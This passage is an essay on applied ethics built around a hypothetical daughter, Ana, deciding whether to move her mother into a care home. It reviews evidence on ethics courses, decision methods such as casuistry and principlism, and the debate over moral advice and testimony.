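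Saunders's order would suit Ana too. If an adviser begins with her mother and brings in a theory only when it raises a new question, Ana is unlikely to think she has to choose a theory first.

### What ethics courses change

Researchers have tested many ethics courses, but rarely on the kind of decision Ana faces. Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The usual measure is an effect size, which is the difference a course made, measured in standard deviations. This lets researchers compare courses that used different tests.

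Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics programmes for scientists in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009), and called the overall effect of 0.42 modest. An effect of that size would put the average student who had taken a course above about 66% of those who hadn't. The results varied with the content of the course, how it was taught and how the researchers measured success. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction*, Waples and colleagues combined results from 25 business ethics programmes. The overall effect was 0.29, and they described the impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness as minimal.

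Later results for science courses look better. The largest analysis covered 66 studies of 106 courses, with 10,069 participants, and found sizable benefits and considerable improvement over the previous decade. The same researchers (Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues) were more cautious in *How Do We Know What Works?*, a critique of how people evaluate such training, where they noted that the courses varied considerably in how well they worked. Mumford (2017) reviewed the evidence on courses for researchers in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training*, written for the National Academies. The committee that requested the review said that several policy questions still needed stronger evidence. A University of Calgary review likewise concludes that ethics training can succeed, but only under certain conditions. It cites a study in which nursing students made better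 ethical decisions after inquiry-based training.

None of this evidence separates the effect of a survey of theories from the effect of the rest of a course. The closest comparison is in *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which combined 75 effect sizes from 30 studies published between 1990 and early 2020. Students gained more knowledge from courses in which they discussed and applied ethical standards. But the courses that were most effective overall got learners emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem, and courses that relied mainly on intellectual deliberation were significantly less effective.

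That is only indirect evidence against theory surveys. A class can deliberate as drily about a case as about Kant, and courses also differ in length, teachers and tests. A proper comparison would randomly assign students to learn the same material through theories or through cases, then give both groups the same new problem.

### Meat, mothers and missing books

Most of these studies used tests or questionnaires, so they provide little evidence of what students do after the course. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) looked at lunch receipts. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read one philosophy article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed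 meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

The researchers also had 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The researchers had also tried food vouchers, but students redeemed too few to show an effect.

A drop of seven percentage points is impressive for an article and an hour's talk. The article, James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism," argues directly for a conclusion, as Lawlor recommends, rather than surveying theories. Rachels argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, that meat production causes a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste isn't a good enough reason. The study therefore suggests that ethical argument can change what people do, but it doesn't particularly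 support presenting several theories side by side. The researchers couldn't say which part of the teaching had made the difference. Whether the students' lunch choices were better depends on whether Rachels is right.

Knowing a lot of ethical theory doesn't seem to reliably improve people's conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) asked 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and staying in touch with one's mother. The ethicists had stricter opinions on some of these, such as eating meat and giving to charity, but they didn't behave clearly better than the other groups on any of the eight.

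Much of this was self-reported, although the researchers could check some of it directly. In an earlier solo study, Schwitzgebel found that obscure ethics books, which mainly philosophers borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing from libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects. When Schönegger and Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, the ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, but they reported eating less meat.

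The professors' ordinary conduct doesn't show that theory is useless for a hard decision. Most of the eight matters, such as ringing one's mother, test whether people do what they already think is right. Marcus struggles with this because he fears his manager, and nobody should expect a lesson on Kant to change that. The professors may also behave better than they would have in another career, which the researchers couldn't test.

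The students' situation also differs from Ana's. They usually consider a written case that already includes the relevant facts, and their choice affects nobody. Ana has to find out the facts while she is tired, ashamed and fond of her mother, and she will have to live with what she chooses. A course might teach her habits that she could use years later, but she has no time to form habits from a theory survey that she reads this evening. The studies of students can show that teaching changes how people reason, and sometimes what they buy for lunch, but none of the students had to decide, as Ana does, whether to break a promise to their mother.

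### Questions for Ana

An adviser can get most of what theory offers Ana by turning each theory into a question. The University of Iowa's handout for medical students, *Moral Event, Moral Frameworks, Four Questions* (2024), partly does this. It condenses virtue ethics to "who we should be," principles to "what we ought to do," and narrative ethics, which pays attention to people's stories and circumstances, to "what is going on." It condenses consequences to "the end justifies the means," the sort of caricature Lawlor feared. These phrases are too general to help Ana, but more specific questions can draw on the same ideas.

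| Source | Question for Ana | What she might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Who will be better or worse off, and have you counted yourself? | She had left out her patients, or her own health |
| Kant | Would you mind if the care home kept its promises to you in the same way? | She would accept being asked for a release, but not being ignored |
| Ross | If you break the promise, what will you owe your mother afterwards? | She owes Rosa an apology and regular visits, even if the move is right |
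| Virtue ethics | Is anything about the way you plan to do this dishonest or unkind? | She was going to say that the move was only for a few weeks |
| Narrative ethics | What was happening when your mother asked you to promise? | Rosa was afraid of being left among strangers |

The adviser shouldn't name the theories, because Ana might start wondering whether she is a Kantian. Ana also shouldn't have to answer all five questions. If she has already been talking about her patients for ten minutes, the utilitarian question would waste her time, and the honesty question may be the only one she needs.

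The answers are considerations, and the adviser can test them as Lawlor would test a student's. Suppose Ana says that she should move Rosa because the home is safer. The adviser can ask whether safety is the only thing that matters. Ana will probably say no, since she wouldn't move her mother to a very safe place if Rosa would be miserable there every day. Safety still counts, but Ana can no longer treat it as enough to settle the question.

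Or suppose she says that a promise to a parent must be kept, without exception. The adviser might ask what she would tell a colleague at the pharmacy who had made the same promise and was about to resign. If Ana would tell the colleague to keep her job, two of Ana's beliefs conflict. She may decide that she has been too hard on herself, or that she would have been too easy on her colleague. Rosa's case may also differ in some way she hasn't mentioned, and the adviser should ask about that before saying anything more.

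## Weighing the particulars to reach a conclusion

After talking to the adviser, Ana looks for the answers she didn't have. Rosa explains that she asked for the promise after visiting her own sister in a care home, where the staff had left her in a wet bed for hours. Ana has a back injury, and her doctor tells her that lifting Rosa alone would probably make it worse. Her brother Luis lives too far away to help at night, but he can pay for 20 hours of help a week. The home near Ana's apartment accepts new residents for a three-month trial. Ana also asks her mother what frightens her about going there, and Rosa says she is afraid of being left alone.

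Ana still has to use these facts to reach a decision. Philosophers and clinicians have developed several methods for doing this. All require judgment at some point, and they differ mainly in what a person can check that judgment against.

### Starting from settled cases

Casuistry is the oldest of these methods. Jonsen and Toulmin revived it in 1988 in *The Abuse of Casuistry*, after studying how the casuists of earlier centuries had reasoned. An adviser who follows them would work roughly like this:

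1. Describe the circumstances. Medieval casuists asked where, when, why, how, by what means, to whom and by whom.
2. Find a paradigm case, which is a similar case on which almost everyone agrees.
3. Compare the two cases and decide whether the differences matter morally.
4. Draw a conclusion as firm as the comparison allows.

If a son made the same promise as Ana and then moved his father into a home so that he could sell the father's house, almost everyone would say he did wrong. If a daughter made the promise and then had a stroke herself, almost everyone would excuse her for breaking it. Ana's case falls between these two. Her back keeps her from getting Rosa out of bed safely, which makes her more like the daughter, but she would also gain from the move, as the son did.

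The difficult part is deciding which resemblance matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of surrogate motherhood, which someone could compare to either hiring a babysitter or prostitution, and concedes that there is little useful to say about how to choose between competing analogies. It also describes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's "additive fallacy," the assumption that a feature must count in the same way in every case. The son's profit makes his behavior worse because it was his reason for breaking his word, but Ana's salary may count in favor of the move because it pays her rent.

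Some casuists bring principles to the cases, while more radical ones think that principles only summarize what people have already concluded about cases. Critics of the radical version argue that nobody can tell which resemblances between cases matter without a principle. Ana's example supports them, because it is hard to explain why selling the father's house is so bad without saying something like "don't break a promise for profit."

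### Four topics on one page

Jonsen also worked with Mark Siegler, a physician, and William Winslade, a lawyer, to develop a method for hospital staff. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* compares the method to the history and physical examination that every medical student learns. Clinicians sort the facts under four topics, always in the same order.

| Topic | What goes under it | Rosa's case |
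|---|---|---|
| Medical indications | Diagnosis, prognosis, treatment options and goals | She has had a stroke and needs help day and night |
| Patient preferences | What the patient wants and values | She doesn't want to be left alone |
| Quality of life | How the patient experiences her life | She needs company as well as nursing |
| Contextual features | Family, law, culture, money and hospital policy | Ana's back and job, Luis's money, the trial stay |

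The clinicians then ask what is at issue, where the conflict lies, and what kind of case this is. They look for a paradigm case and ask whether theirs differs from it in ways that matter ethically. So the method ends in casuistry. Going through the four topics first keeps people from comparing cases before they have all the facts. No topic counts for more than the others.

An empty box under "patient preferences" would have alerted the staff on Rosa's ward. The method suits Ana less well because it centers on the patient. Ana's injury and livelihood end up in the last box with the insurance, although they affect the decision as much as almost anything else.

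### Weighing duties and principles

Someone who follows Ross first lists every pro tanto duty that bears on the case. If she can't fulfil them all, she judges which matters most in the circumstances and acts on that one. In Ross's example, a person who has promised to meet someone can prevent a serious accident only by breaking the promise, and any decent person would agree that she should break it. The promise still counts, and Furlan writes in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* that it arguably keeps all its original force.

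Ana's duties of fidelity and gratitude both seem to favor keeping Rosa at home. The duty not to harm people counts against both options, since the staff of a care home might neglect Rosa, and Ana might drop her at three in the morning. Ross could see "no general rules" for comparing such duties, and he relied on the judgment of people with a good upbringing.

Beauchamp and Childress's four principles are a shorter list for use in medicine. Under respect for autonomy, Ana's adviser would ask what Rosa wants and whether she understands her options. Doing good would cover company and nursing, and avoiding harm would cover neglect and falls. Justice may be the most useful of the four here, because it would lead the adviser to ask why Ana should give up her career when Luis gives up only some money, which nobody has asked. Distance is part of the answer, but Luis could still come one weekend a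 month.

### Clouser and Gert's objection

The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert thought that a list like this was hardly a method. In a 1990 article, they coined the disparaging name "principlism" for Beauchamp and Childress's approach. They later developed their criticism in a book with Charles Culver, and Annoni (2026) sets it out in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*.

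They argued that a principle stated by Mill or Kant sums up a whole theory, which a person can consult when unsure how to apply the principle. Beauchamp and Childress took one idea from each of several theories without keeping the theories themselves. On this view, their principles are chapter headings that remind people of things to consider. The critics wrote that the headings "provide a guide only when no guide is needed," because they aren't ranked and so can't help when two of them conflict.

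They also complained of an "anthology syndrome," in which clinicians meet ideas from incompatible theories and pick whichever appeals to them for the case. Ana found the same fault in the theory survey. If an adviser told her that autonomy favors Rosa's wishes, that beneficence favors good nursing and that the decision was hers, she would be no better off than with the textbook.

One way to avoid this is to rank the principles. The bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt put autonomy above beneficence, for example, and Furlan describes several other rankings. But no ranking seems right for every case. If Rosa's autonomy always came first, she could perhaps refuse to move, but it wouldn't follow that she could require Ana to resign. Beauchamp and Childress doubt that any ranking would hold up over time, and they say they offer a practical framework rather than a philosophical theory. The philosopher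 John McMillan says newcomers to bioethics tend to supply their own ranking, by classifying a problem under one of the principles and then giving priority to autonomy.

The four principles do have one advantage over a survey of theories, because a person can believe in all four at once, as most people do. She then has to decide how much each one matters in this case, and facts about the case can help her with that. A survey leaves her with rivals to choose between, since she can't consistently believe both that only consequences matter and that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences.

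### Making the norms more specific

Beauchamp and Childress's main reply to the charge of emptiness was specification, which they borrowed from the philosopher Henry Richardson. To specify a norm, a person adds details about who, when, why or how until it is clear what the norm requires in the case. Richardson requires that anyone who follows the new norm also be following the original, so she can't replace an inconvenient norm with a different one.

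This condition rules out a tempting move for Ana. She might like to turn "keep your promises" into "protect your mother from whatever made her ask for the promise." But she promised never to put Rosa in a care home, and making sure that Rosa has company in a care home isn't a way of keeping that promise. The following specifications are more honest:

- "Keep your promises" becomes "keep a promise to your mother unless she freely releases you from it."
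- "Repay your mother's care" becomes "make sure she isn't left alone or neglected."
- "Look after yourself" becomes "don't do lifting that is likely to injure you."

These norms seemed to conflict when stated generally. Now that they are more specific, Ana may be able to follow all of them without deciding whether promises matter more than health, as long as Rosa agrees to the move and has enough company afterwards.

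If two norms still conflict after this, the person has to balance them. Beauchamp and Childress allow her to override one only if she has good reasons, a realistic chance of achieving her aim and no morally better alternative. She must also infringe the norm as little as possible, limit the bad effects and treat everyone impartially. If Ana resigned from her job tomorrow, or signed the admission papers without telling Rosa, she would fail the condition about alternatives because she hasn't tried the obvious ones.

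Clouser, Gert and Culver objected that two people can specify the same principle in opposite ways, each claiming to have done it properly, so specification is better suited to justifying a decision afterwards than to making one. Ana, for example, could have written "keep a promise to your mother unless it would cost you your salary." Richardson answers that a specification has to fit with the person's other convictions, and that she may revise the specification or the convictions until they fit. Ana wouldn't accept a similar exception from a care home that left Rosa's calls unanswered to save money, so she has a reason to reject the salary exception for herself.

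The critics proposed their own test. A person describes the case using only features that anyone could understand, then asks what would happen if everyone knew that people were allowed to act this way. Under this test, as under Kant's, Ana may ask for a release from her promise, but she may not break it just to protect her salary. The test is good, and an adviser can use it without adopting the rest of the theory. But its inventors accept that reasonable people will sometimes disagree about the result. The act is then morally controversial, and even this systematic theory leaves the decision to judgment.

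Annoni agrees with the critics that principlism lacks a unified foundation, but argues that they were wrong to try to derive medical ethics from common morality alone, because doctors have duties that come with their role. Daughters have such duties too. Rules that bind everyone, such as the one against lying, don't explain why Ana owes Rosa more than a kind neighbor does.

The "uncodifiability thesis," which Furlan defends, is another reason to expect judgment at the end. It holds that nobody can list all the exceptions to a moral principle. If that is right, Ana could keep adding clauses to her norms forever and still meet a case they didn't cover, although she only needs them to cover this one.

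### A meeting about Rosa

Hospital staff often do this kind of reasoning together. In *The Care Dialog*, Schuchter and Heller (2017) describe the Nijmegen method, a well-known format in which a moderator leads ward staff through four steps. First they define the ethical problem. Then they review the medical, nursing, social, ideological and organizational facts. Next they assess the arguments in light of ethical norms, usually the four principles. Finally, they make a decision and summarize the main reasons for it.

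A meeting helps because different people know different facts. On Rosa's ward, the physiotherapist might know how many people it takes to get her out of bed, and a night nurse might mention that Rosa often rings just to have someone in the room. The norms come in only at the third step, so nobody has to argue about autonomy before hearing these facts.

Schuchter and Heller think methods of this kind leave too much out. The team consists of professionals, and even when relatives attend, the doctors' and nurses' views may carry more weight, particularly if someone presents the case in medical language. These methods also leave little room for feelings. The staff begin by assuming they have a dilemma to solve, although most ethical questions in a nursing home concern everyday life rather than treatment. Schuchter and Heller prefer an approach based on the ethics of care, in which people pay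 close attention to one another's relationships and stories. They argue that this can reveal options nobody had noticed.

That happens in Ana's case once she takes Rosa's fear seriously. She had been asking where her mother should live, but Rosa is more worried about who will be with her.

### What Ana should do

| What Ana learned | What it changes |
|---|---|
| A care home neglected Rosa's sister | Rosa's fear is reasonable, so Ana has to find out how this home treats people, especially at night |
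| Ana has a back injury | Resigning probably wouldn't allow her to keep the promise for long |
| Luis can pay for 20 hours a week | This is too little to keep Rosa at home while Ana works, but it could buy a lot of company |
| The home offers a trial stay | Nobody has to make a permanent decision now |
| Rosa fears being left alone | A place with company could give her much of what she wanted from the promise |

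The back injury counts heavily against resigning. If Ana gave up her job, Luis's money would pay for 20 hours of care a week, leaving her to cover the other 148, including every night. A hoist would help with the lifting, but not with the lack of sleep. If she kept her job and Rosa stayed at home, Ana would be out for at least 40 hours a week, and Luis could pay for only 20 of them. Rosa would spend the rest alone, which is what she fears.

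The same 20 hours would be much more useful in the care home, where the staff would do the nursing. Luis could pay someone Rosa likes to sit with her for four hours every weekday while Ana is at work, and Ana could come in the evenings. The trial stay makes this easier to accept, because Rosa can leave if it goes badly. Together these arrangements make a third option besides resigning and moving Rosa for good. Ana couldn't have thought of it when she first asked for advice, because it depends on three facts she didn't have.

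So Ana should ask Rosa to agree to the three-month trial, with a paid companion on weekdays and a visit from Ana every evening. She should keep her job. Before Rosa goes in, Ana should visit the home late at night without warning and see how long people wait when they ring. (Whether an adviser should tell her all this, or let her work it out, is a separate question.)

A trial also makes sense because everyone is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia connects this way of learning with Mill's phrase "experiments in living," meaning that people can try something, see whether it works, and learn what they mean by "working." Rosa might discover that she minds the food more than the nights. Ana is also exhausted, and the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person in her state may have a good reason not to act on her own assessment of a big decision. His example was a woman who has to decide about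 an investment after a long day. A trial would let Ana postpone the permanent decision, though she can't postpone everything.

The trial may be a trial in name only. After three months Ana will have got used to sleeping, and she may find it easy to decide that her mother has settled. She should keep Rosa's room as it is and agree with Rosa beforehand on what would end the stay, such as Rosa saying that she wants to leave, or the staff repeatedly failing to come when she calls. They would also need a plan for what to do next. If Ana never intends to bring Rosa back, she is deceiving her, and Rosa's agreement doesn't release Ana from any obligation.

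The conclusion would be reversed if Rosa had said that she dreaded leaving her own home, even for a place full of company, because the care home could then give her nothing she wanted from the promise. Ana should in that case try three months at home first, taking leave from work if she can get it, with a hoist and Luis's 20 hours for rest. The care would probably be worse, and Ana would find it much harder. But Rosa can still say what she wants, and she would be asking for what Ana had promised.

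### Is weighing just intuition?

Critics say that a person who claims to have weighed her duties has only consulted her feelings and described the result in grander terms. Richardson objected that intuitive balancing suffers from "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding." The Stanford Encyclopedia partly supports this objection. If someone decides that she should prevent the accident and then adds that this duty was stronger, she has repeated her conclusion without giving a reason for it.

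An adviser can answer that very little of the reasoning about Ana was weighing in this sense. Most of it was arithmetic about hours or finding out what Rosa was afraid of, and these removed much of the conflict before any weighing began. Some intuition remains, as in the judgment that Rosa's wish to stay at home would justify a hard three months for Ana, which someone could reasonably reject. But a utilitarian who gives Rosa 6 points and Ana minus 5 is also relying on intuition, and the numbers make that harder to notice.

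The worry about bias is more serious. Ana wants to keep her job, and the adviser may have put his own mother in a home. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people often can't give any reasons for their moral intuitions, and that the order in which they read about cases affects their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this order effect even in professional philosophers. A person who weighs considerations in her head could easily reach the conclusion she wanted and believe she had based it on the facts.

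The best reply is that an adviser can look for bias once the reasons have been stated. He can go through the facts twice, starting first with Ana's back and then with Rosa's sister, to see whether he reaches the same conclusion. He can also ask whether anyone would have suggested that Luis resign if Luis lived nearby and had the bad back, and Ana lived far away and had the money. If not, the adviser has been treating care as a daughter's job. Rosa and Luis should hear the reasoning too, because their interests differ from Ana's and they will notice different mistakes. None of this guarantees an unbiased answer, particularly if everyone involved shares the same prejudice.

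The remaining objection is that nobody else can check the result. In *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Orr and Shelton describe a practice that answers much of this objection. Their written report sets out the ethical question and then tells the patient's story, including every fact the consultant will use later. The consultant rereads the story before starting the analysis to make sure nothing is missing. Orr and Shelton don't allow new facts in the discussion or the recommendations, because a reader who found one there might doubt the rest. They also warn that hospital charts often contain little information about a patient's home life, or contain errors about it.

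If Ana's adviser wrote such a report, Luis could point out that he can pay for 30 hours, or a nurse could say that the home has only one person on duty at night. Either could then see how that affected the conclusion. They couldn't check in the same way whether the adviser had given the promise enough weight. Two careful readers might disagree about that, as judges do about the same evidence, but they would know what they disagreed about.

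### When neither option is better

Sometimes a person weighs everything carefully and still can't find a best option. Suppose the trial goes well and Rosa agrees to stay in care permanently. Ana then has to choose between two good homes, one near her apartment and another with a garden, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it better, so Ana should choose the home with the garden if it also offered Rosa a free monthly haircut. But she would still be torn, and that wouldn't be irrational. So the homes don't seem to be equal, either.

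The philosopher Ruth Chang calls options like these "on a par." She thinks this is a fourth way two options can compare, besides one being better than, worse than or equal to the other. She also argues that the homes can be compared. A dreadful home near Ana's apartment would clearly be worse than the one with the garden, so those two are comparable. We could then improve the dreadful home in tiny steps until it was as good as the real one near the apartment. It is hard to believe that one tiny step, such as making the dining room slightly warmer, could make it impossible to compare with the home with the garden. So the real homes must be comparable too, although neither is better and they aren't equal.

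Not everyone accepts this. By similar steps, a person could argue that a man never goes bald, because losing one hair can't make the difference. Some philosophers think that "better" is just a vague word, and others think that one home is better and Ana doesn't know which. An adviser can't settle that dispute, but he can ask Ana whether she could realistically learn anything that would decide the choice. If she could, she should find it out, since people sometimes call a choice a toss-up because they are tired of thinking about it.

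If she couldn't, the adviser could still rule out the homes that are clearly worse and tell Ana that neither of the other two would be a mistake, so she needn't keep looking for the right answer. Chang also thinks that when options are on a par, people can create a new reason to choose one by committing themselves to it. Ana could decide to be the daughter who drops in every morning on her way to work, or the one who spends long Sundays in the garden with her mother. But Rosa will be living in the home, so she should choose first.

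## Whether an adviser should state a conclusion

The adviser has concluded that Ana should keep her job and ask Rosa to agree to a three-month trial in the care home. He could tell her so, or he could give her the facts and leave the conclusion to her, as the textbook did. For much of the twentieth century, many leading moral philosophers in Britain thought that giving people answers to moral questions was not part of a philosopher's job.

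### Moore, Broad and Ayer

In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics," the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore wrote that it isn't the ethical philosopher's business "to give personal advice or exhortation." He accepted that such advice could be true. He wrote that when one man asks another which school his son should attend, the answer is an ethical judgment, and a complete ethics would contain the principles for assessing it. But there are too many people and events for any science to judge them one by one. Chemists study oxygen in general rather than the oxygen in one jar, and Moore thought philosophers should study goodness in the same way.

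Moore called casuistry the goal of ethics, because casuists try to discover which kinds of action are good. He thought they had failed so far because they couldn't tell which features gave a case its value, so they often treated two cases as alike when they weren't. Anyone who compares Ana with the son who sold his father's house could make the same mistake. But Moore's point is a weak argument against advising Ana, since a doctor who has studied physiology can treat Rosa even though no physiology textbook mentions her.

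C. D. Broad gave a more practical reason in 1940, when he wrote that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Ten years earlier, he had compared ethical theory to the mathematics of a golf ball's flight, which doesn't help anyone play golf. A. J. Ayer went further in 1949, holding that moral judgments express attitudes and so can't be true or false. He thought a philosopher could analyze what people are doing when they make these judgments, but that the analysis was neutral about how anyone should act, so it was a mistake to look to it for guidance.

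Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, quotes both men and finds Broad's remark about special information odd in its context. The remark comes from an article on the wartime tribunals that decided whether conscientious objectors could avoid military service. Broad argued there that it was almost impossible to judge whether another person's objection was really a matter of conscience, and he called this a strong ground against setting up the tribunals at all. This came very close to telling a government what to do. Ayer was more consistent, but he accepted that a philosopher would sometimes make moral judgments, as long as nobody mistook them for results of his philosophy. So even if Ayer was right, Ana's adviser could still state a conclusion as a friend.

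Some philosophers still hold a version of this view. Levine, in *philosophers dispensing advice*, describes a television interview in which Jonathan Dancy said that philosophers shouldn't give moral advice, and implied that people's ethical judgments are already fairly good. Levine agrees about advice, but finds it much more controversial to say that philosophers should avoid practical moral issues altogether.

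### Singer on moral experts

Singer first attacked the older view in *Moral Experts* (1972). He thought the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had a better argument for it than Broad did. Ryle argued that a person can't forget the difference between right and wrong, only stop caring about it, and concluded that an honest man isn't an expert at anything. Singer replied that being honest is often simple, but that people also have to decide what to do when honesty conflicts with charity. Someone who cares a great deal about doing right might still not know whether to tell a rich man that he has overpaid them or give the extra money to famine relief.

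To answer a question like this, a person has to gather information, decide what is relevant, combine it with her moral views and watch for bias. Singer's main example is someone who wonders whether to eat meat. She would need to know about animal suffering, farming methods, human health and the world's food supply, and her liking for meat might distort her reasoning. Singer argued that someone with plenty of time and a good knowledge of moral concepts and arguments should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone without them.

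The argument is modest, but it applies better to the question of whether to eat meat than to Ana's decision about her mother. One philosopher can spend a year studying farms, and everybody else can use what he learns. Ana needed to know what Rosa had seen in her sister's care home, which nobody could have found in a library. Until the adviser asks, Ana and the night nurse know more about the situation than he does. His advantages are that he has time, knows the arguments and won't have to get up at night himself. So by Singer's own standard, Ana has little reason to listen to an adviser who hasn't asked her any questions, however much philosophy he has read.

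### Reasons to hold back

The adviser can tell Ana what he thinks without taking the decision from her, because she can reject his conclusion. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi, 2018) distinguishes deliberation, which can include advice, from the decision that follows it. The most common reason for withholding a conclusion is respect for Ana's right to decide, but she asked for one, and refusing to answer an adult's question for her own good isn't obviously a way of respecting her.

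An argument for a conclusion can also leave her with a real choice. Singer describes people who believe they must save a child drowning in a pond, even if it ruins their expensive shoes, but needn't give a similar amount of money to save a child abroad. He thinks these beliefs conflict. A person who agrees with him can start giving money or, if she can bear to, decide that she may leave the child in the pond.

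Reasonable people disagree about how much a promise to a parent should count, so an adviser who states one conclusion might make the question seem more settled than it is. He can mostly avoid this by adding that a thoughtful person could give the promise more weight. Some of his advice isn't controversial, since hardly anyone thinks Ana should lie to Rosa about how long she will be staying. Archard (2011) rejects the argument that philosophers disagree too much to have moral expertise, even though his title, *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, shows that he doesn't want them to act as experts.

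Ana may also wonder how to tell whether the adviser is any good. She can check a plumber's work by turning on the tap, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that people have no independent way to check someone's moral judgment. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people can't check their own moral judgment independently either, so this gives Ana no reason to prefer hers. People also trust what others say they saw, although they can only check other people's eyesight by using their own. Ana needs a reason to think that the adviser is reliable about this question, such as having seen him judge similar matters well, but he doesn't have to be right about every moral question.

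The worry about undue influence is harder to answer. Ana is exhausted, and an adviser who sounds certain could push her into something she would otherwise refuse. Clinicians similarly feared that the supposed moral authority of hospital ethics committees might weaken that of the doctors treating the patient.

A theory survey's author also influences Ana, although a survey looks safer than a stated conclusion. Three of the textbook's four theories treat a promise as important apart from its effects, so she could easily conclude that morality mostly favors keeping Rosa at home. She might have formed the opposite impression if the textbook had included a second kind of utilitarian instead of Ross. No list of theories is neutral, and Ana probably doesn't know enough about the alternatives to notice what the author left out. With the adviser, she can at least see that he wants her to keep her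 job, and she can argue with him.

That doesn't remove the pressure, especially if the adviser is Ana's doctor or boss. He can reduce it by asking for her opinion before giving his own, and by telling her what would change his mind.

### Taking someone's word for it

Moral testimony is another person's word that an act is right or wrong, taken as a reason to believe it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, begins with the puzzle that it seems fine to trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, but odd to trust her about whether it is wrong to eat them. Hills is mainly interested in "pure" moral testimony, which comes without reasons. In her view, people should ideally base their moral judgments on moral understanding instead, which she describes as a set of abilities. If Ana understands why she should ask Rosa to try the care home, she can:

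- follow someone else's explanation of why
- explain it in her own words
- work out the conclusion when someone gives her the reasons, and the reasons when someone gives her the conclusion
- do both of these in a similar case where the details are different

People usually acquire these abilities through practice, much as they learn to ride a bicycle, so Ana can't normally get them by believing what someone tells her.

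Hills argues that a right action has no moral worth if the person doing it doesn't understand why it is right. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because it is good for business. Hills adds the case of someone who gives the right change only because another person told her it was right. She may mean well, but she isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. Ana would be in the same position if she arranged the trial only because the adviser told her to.

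Ana may not care much about the moral worth of her action, but she would also have a practical problem. Suppose the home cuts its night staff in the sixth week. If Ana knows the plan depended on someone coming when Rosa calls, she will see at once that it is in trouble, but if she knows only that a sensible person recommended the trial, she will have to go back and ask him.

Sliwa thinks moral testimony doesn't deserve its bad reputation, because people ask for moral advice all the time and are often right to. A couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. A journalist going somewhere dangerous asks whether being vague with her family would be lying. A girl asks whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. The couple have good reason to distrust their own judgment, since they would benefit from the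 extra money. The girl's adviser may just be better at telling teasing from bullying, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

On this view, the examples that make moral testimony look bad are bad for other reasons. Sliwa imagines a man who sees a child drowning and rings a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. His need to ask is alarming, but since he doesn't know the answer, he should ask. On a controversial question such as whether to eat meat, the trouble is that an equally reliable friend might have given the opposite answer. The same problem arises outside ethics, since the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by believing one of the experts. Other people ask because they want somebody to blame, or because they have given up making decisions for themselves. One of Sliwa's characters, Maria, has so little confidence that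 she leaves every moral decision to her husband. An adviser should worry if Ana starts to rely on him in the same way.

Hills and Sliwa disagree less than they first appear to. Hills accepts that some people should defer to others, such as a man who opposes sexism but often can't see it, and who might do well to believe the women who can. She calls trusting moral testimony typically less than ideal rather than always unacceptable. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that it may be less than ideal but denies that people would do better to ignore testimony they know to be reliable. Hills says it is still disputed whether Sliwa has explained everything that seems odd about trusting moral testimony.

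Hills and Sliwa disagree about what a person should do after getting advice. Hills wants her to examine it critically. Sliwa answers that someone who asked for advice because she was biased may use the extra thinking to talk herself out of a good answer. If a friend tells Marcus to ask his manager tonight for permission to warn Dee about her job, Marcus would do better to call the manager than to reflect on the advice, because he could easily find a reason to wait until Monday.

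### Advice that gives its reasons

Much of this dispute disappears if the adviser gives reasons for his conclusion. Hills does not object to people taking advice and talking problems through, because that exercises their moral understanding. Sliwa notes that if you tell someone her plan is wrong because it is cruel, she can learn both that it is wrong and why. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferential from cooperative testimony and argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding.

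Learning all the explanations in a theory survey wouldn't give Ana moral understanding, even though the survey might seem even better by Hills's standard because it leaves her to make up her own mind. In Hills's account, a person can understand why something is true only if it is true and she judges that it is, and the survey explains several conclusions that can't all be true.

Hearing the reasons once may not be enough, either. The adviser can use Hills's list of abilities to check whether Ana understands the plan. He might ask her to explain it as she would to Rosa, and then ask what she would do if Luis stopped paying for the weekday companion. If she says that Rosa would be alone too much and they would have to think again, she has understood the plan and no longer depends on his word. If she can only repeat what he told her, he should go over the plan with her again.

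### The same dispute in hospitals

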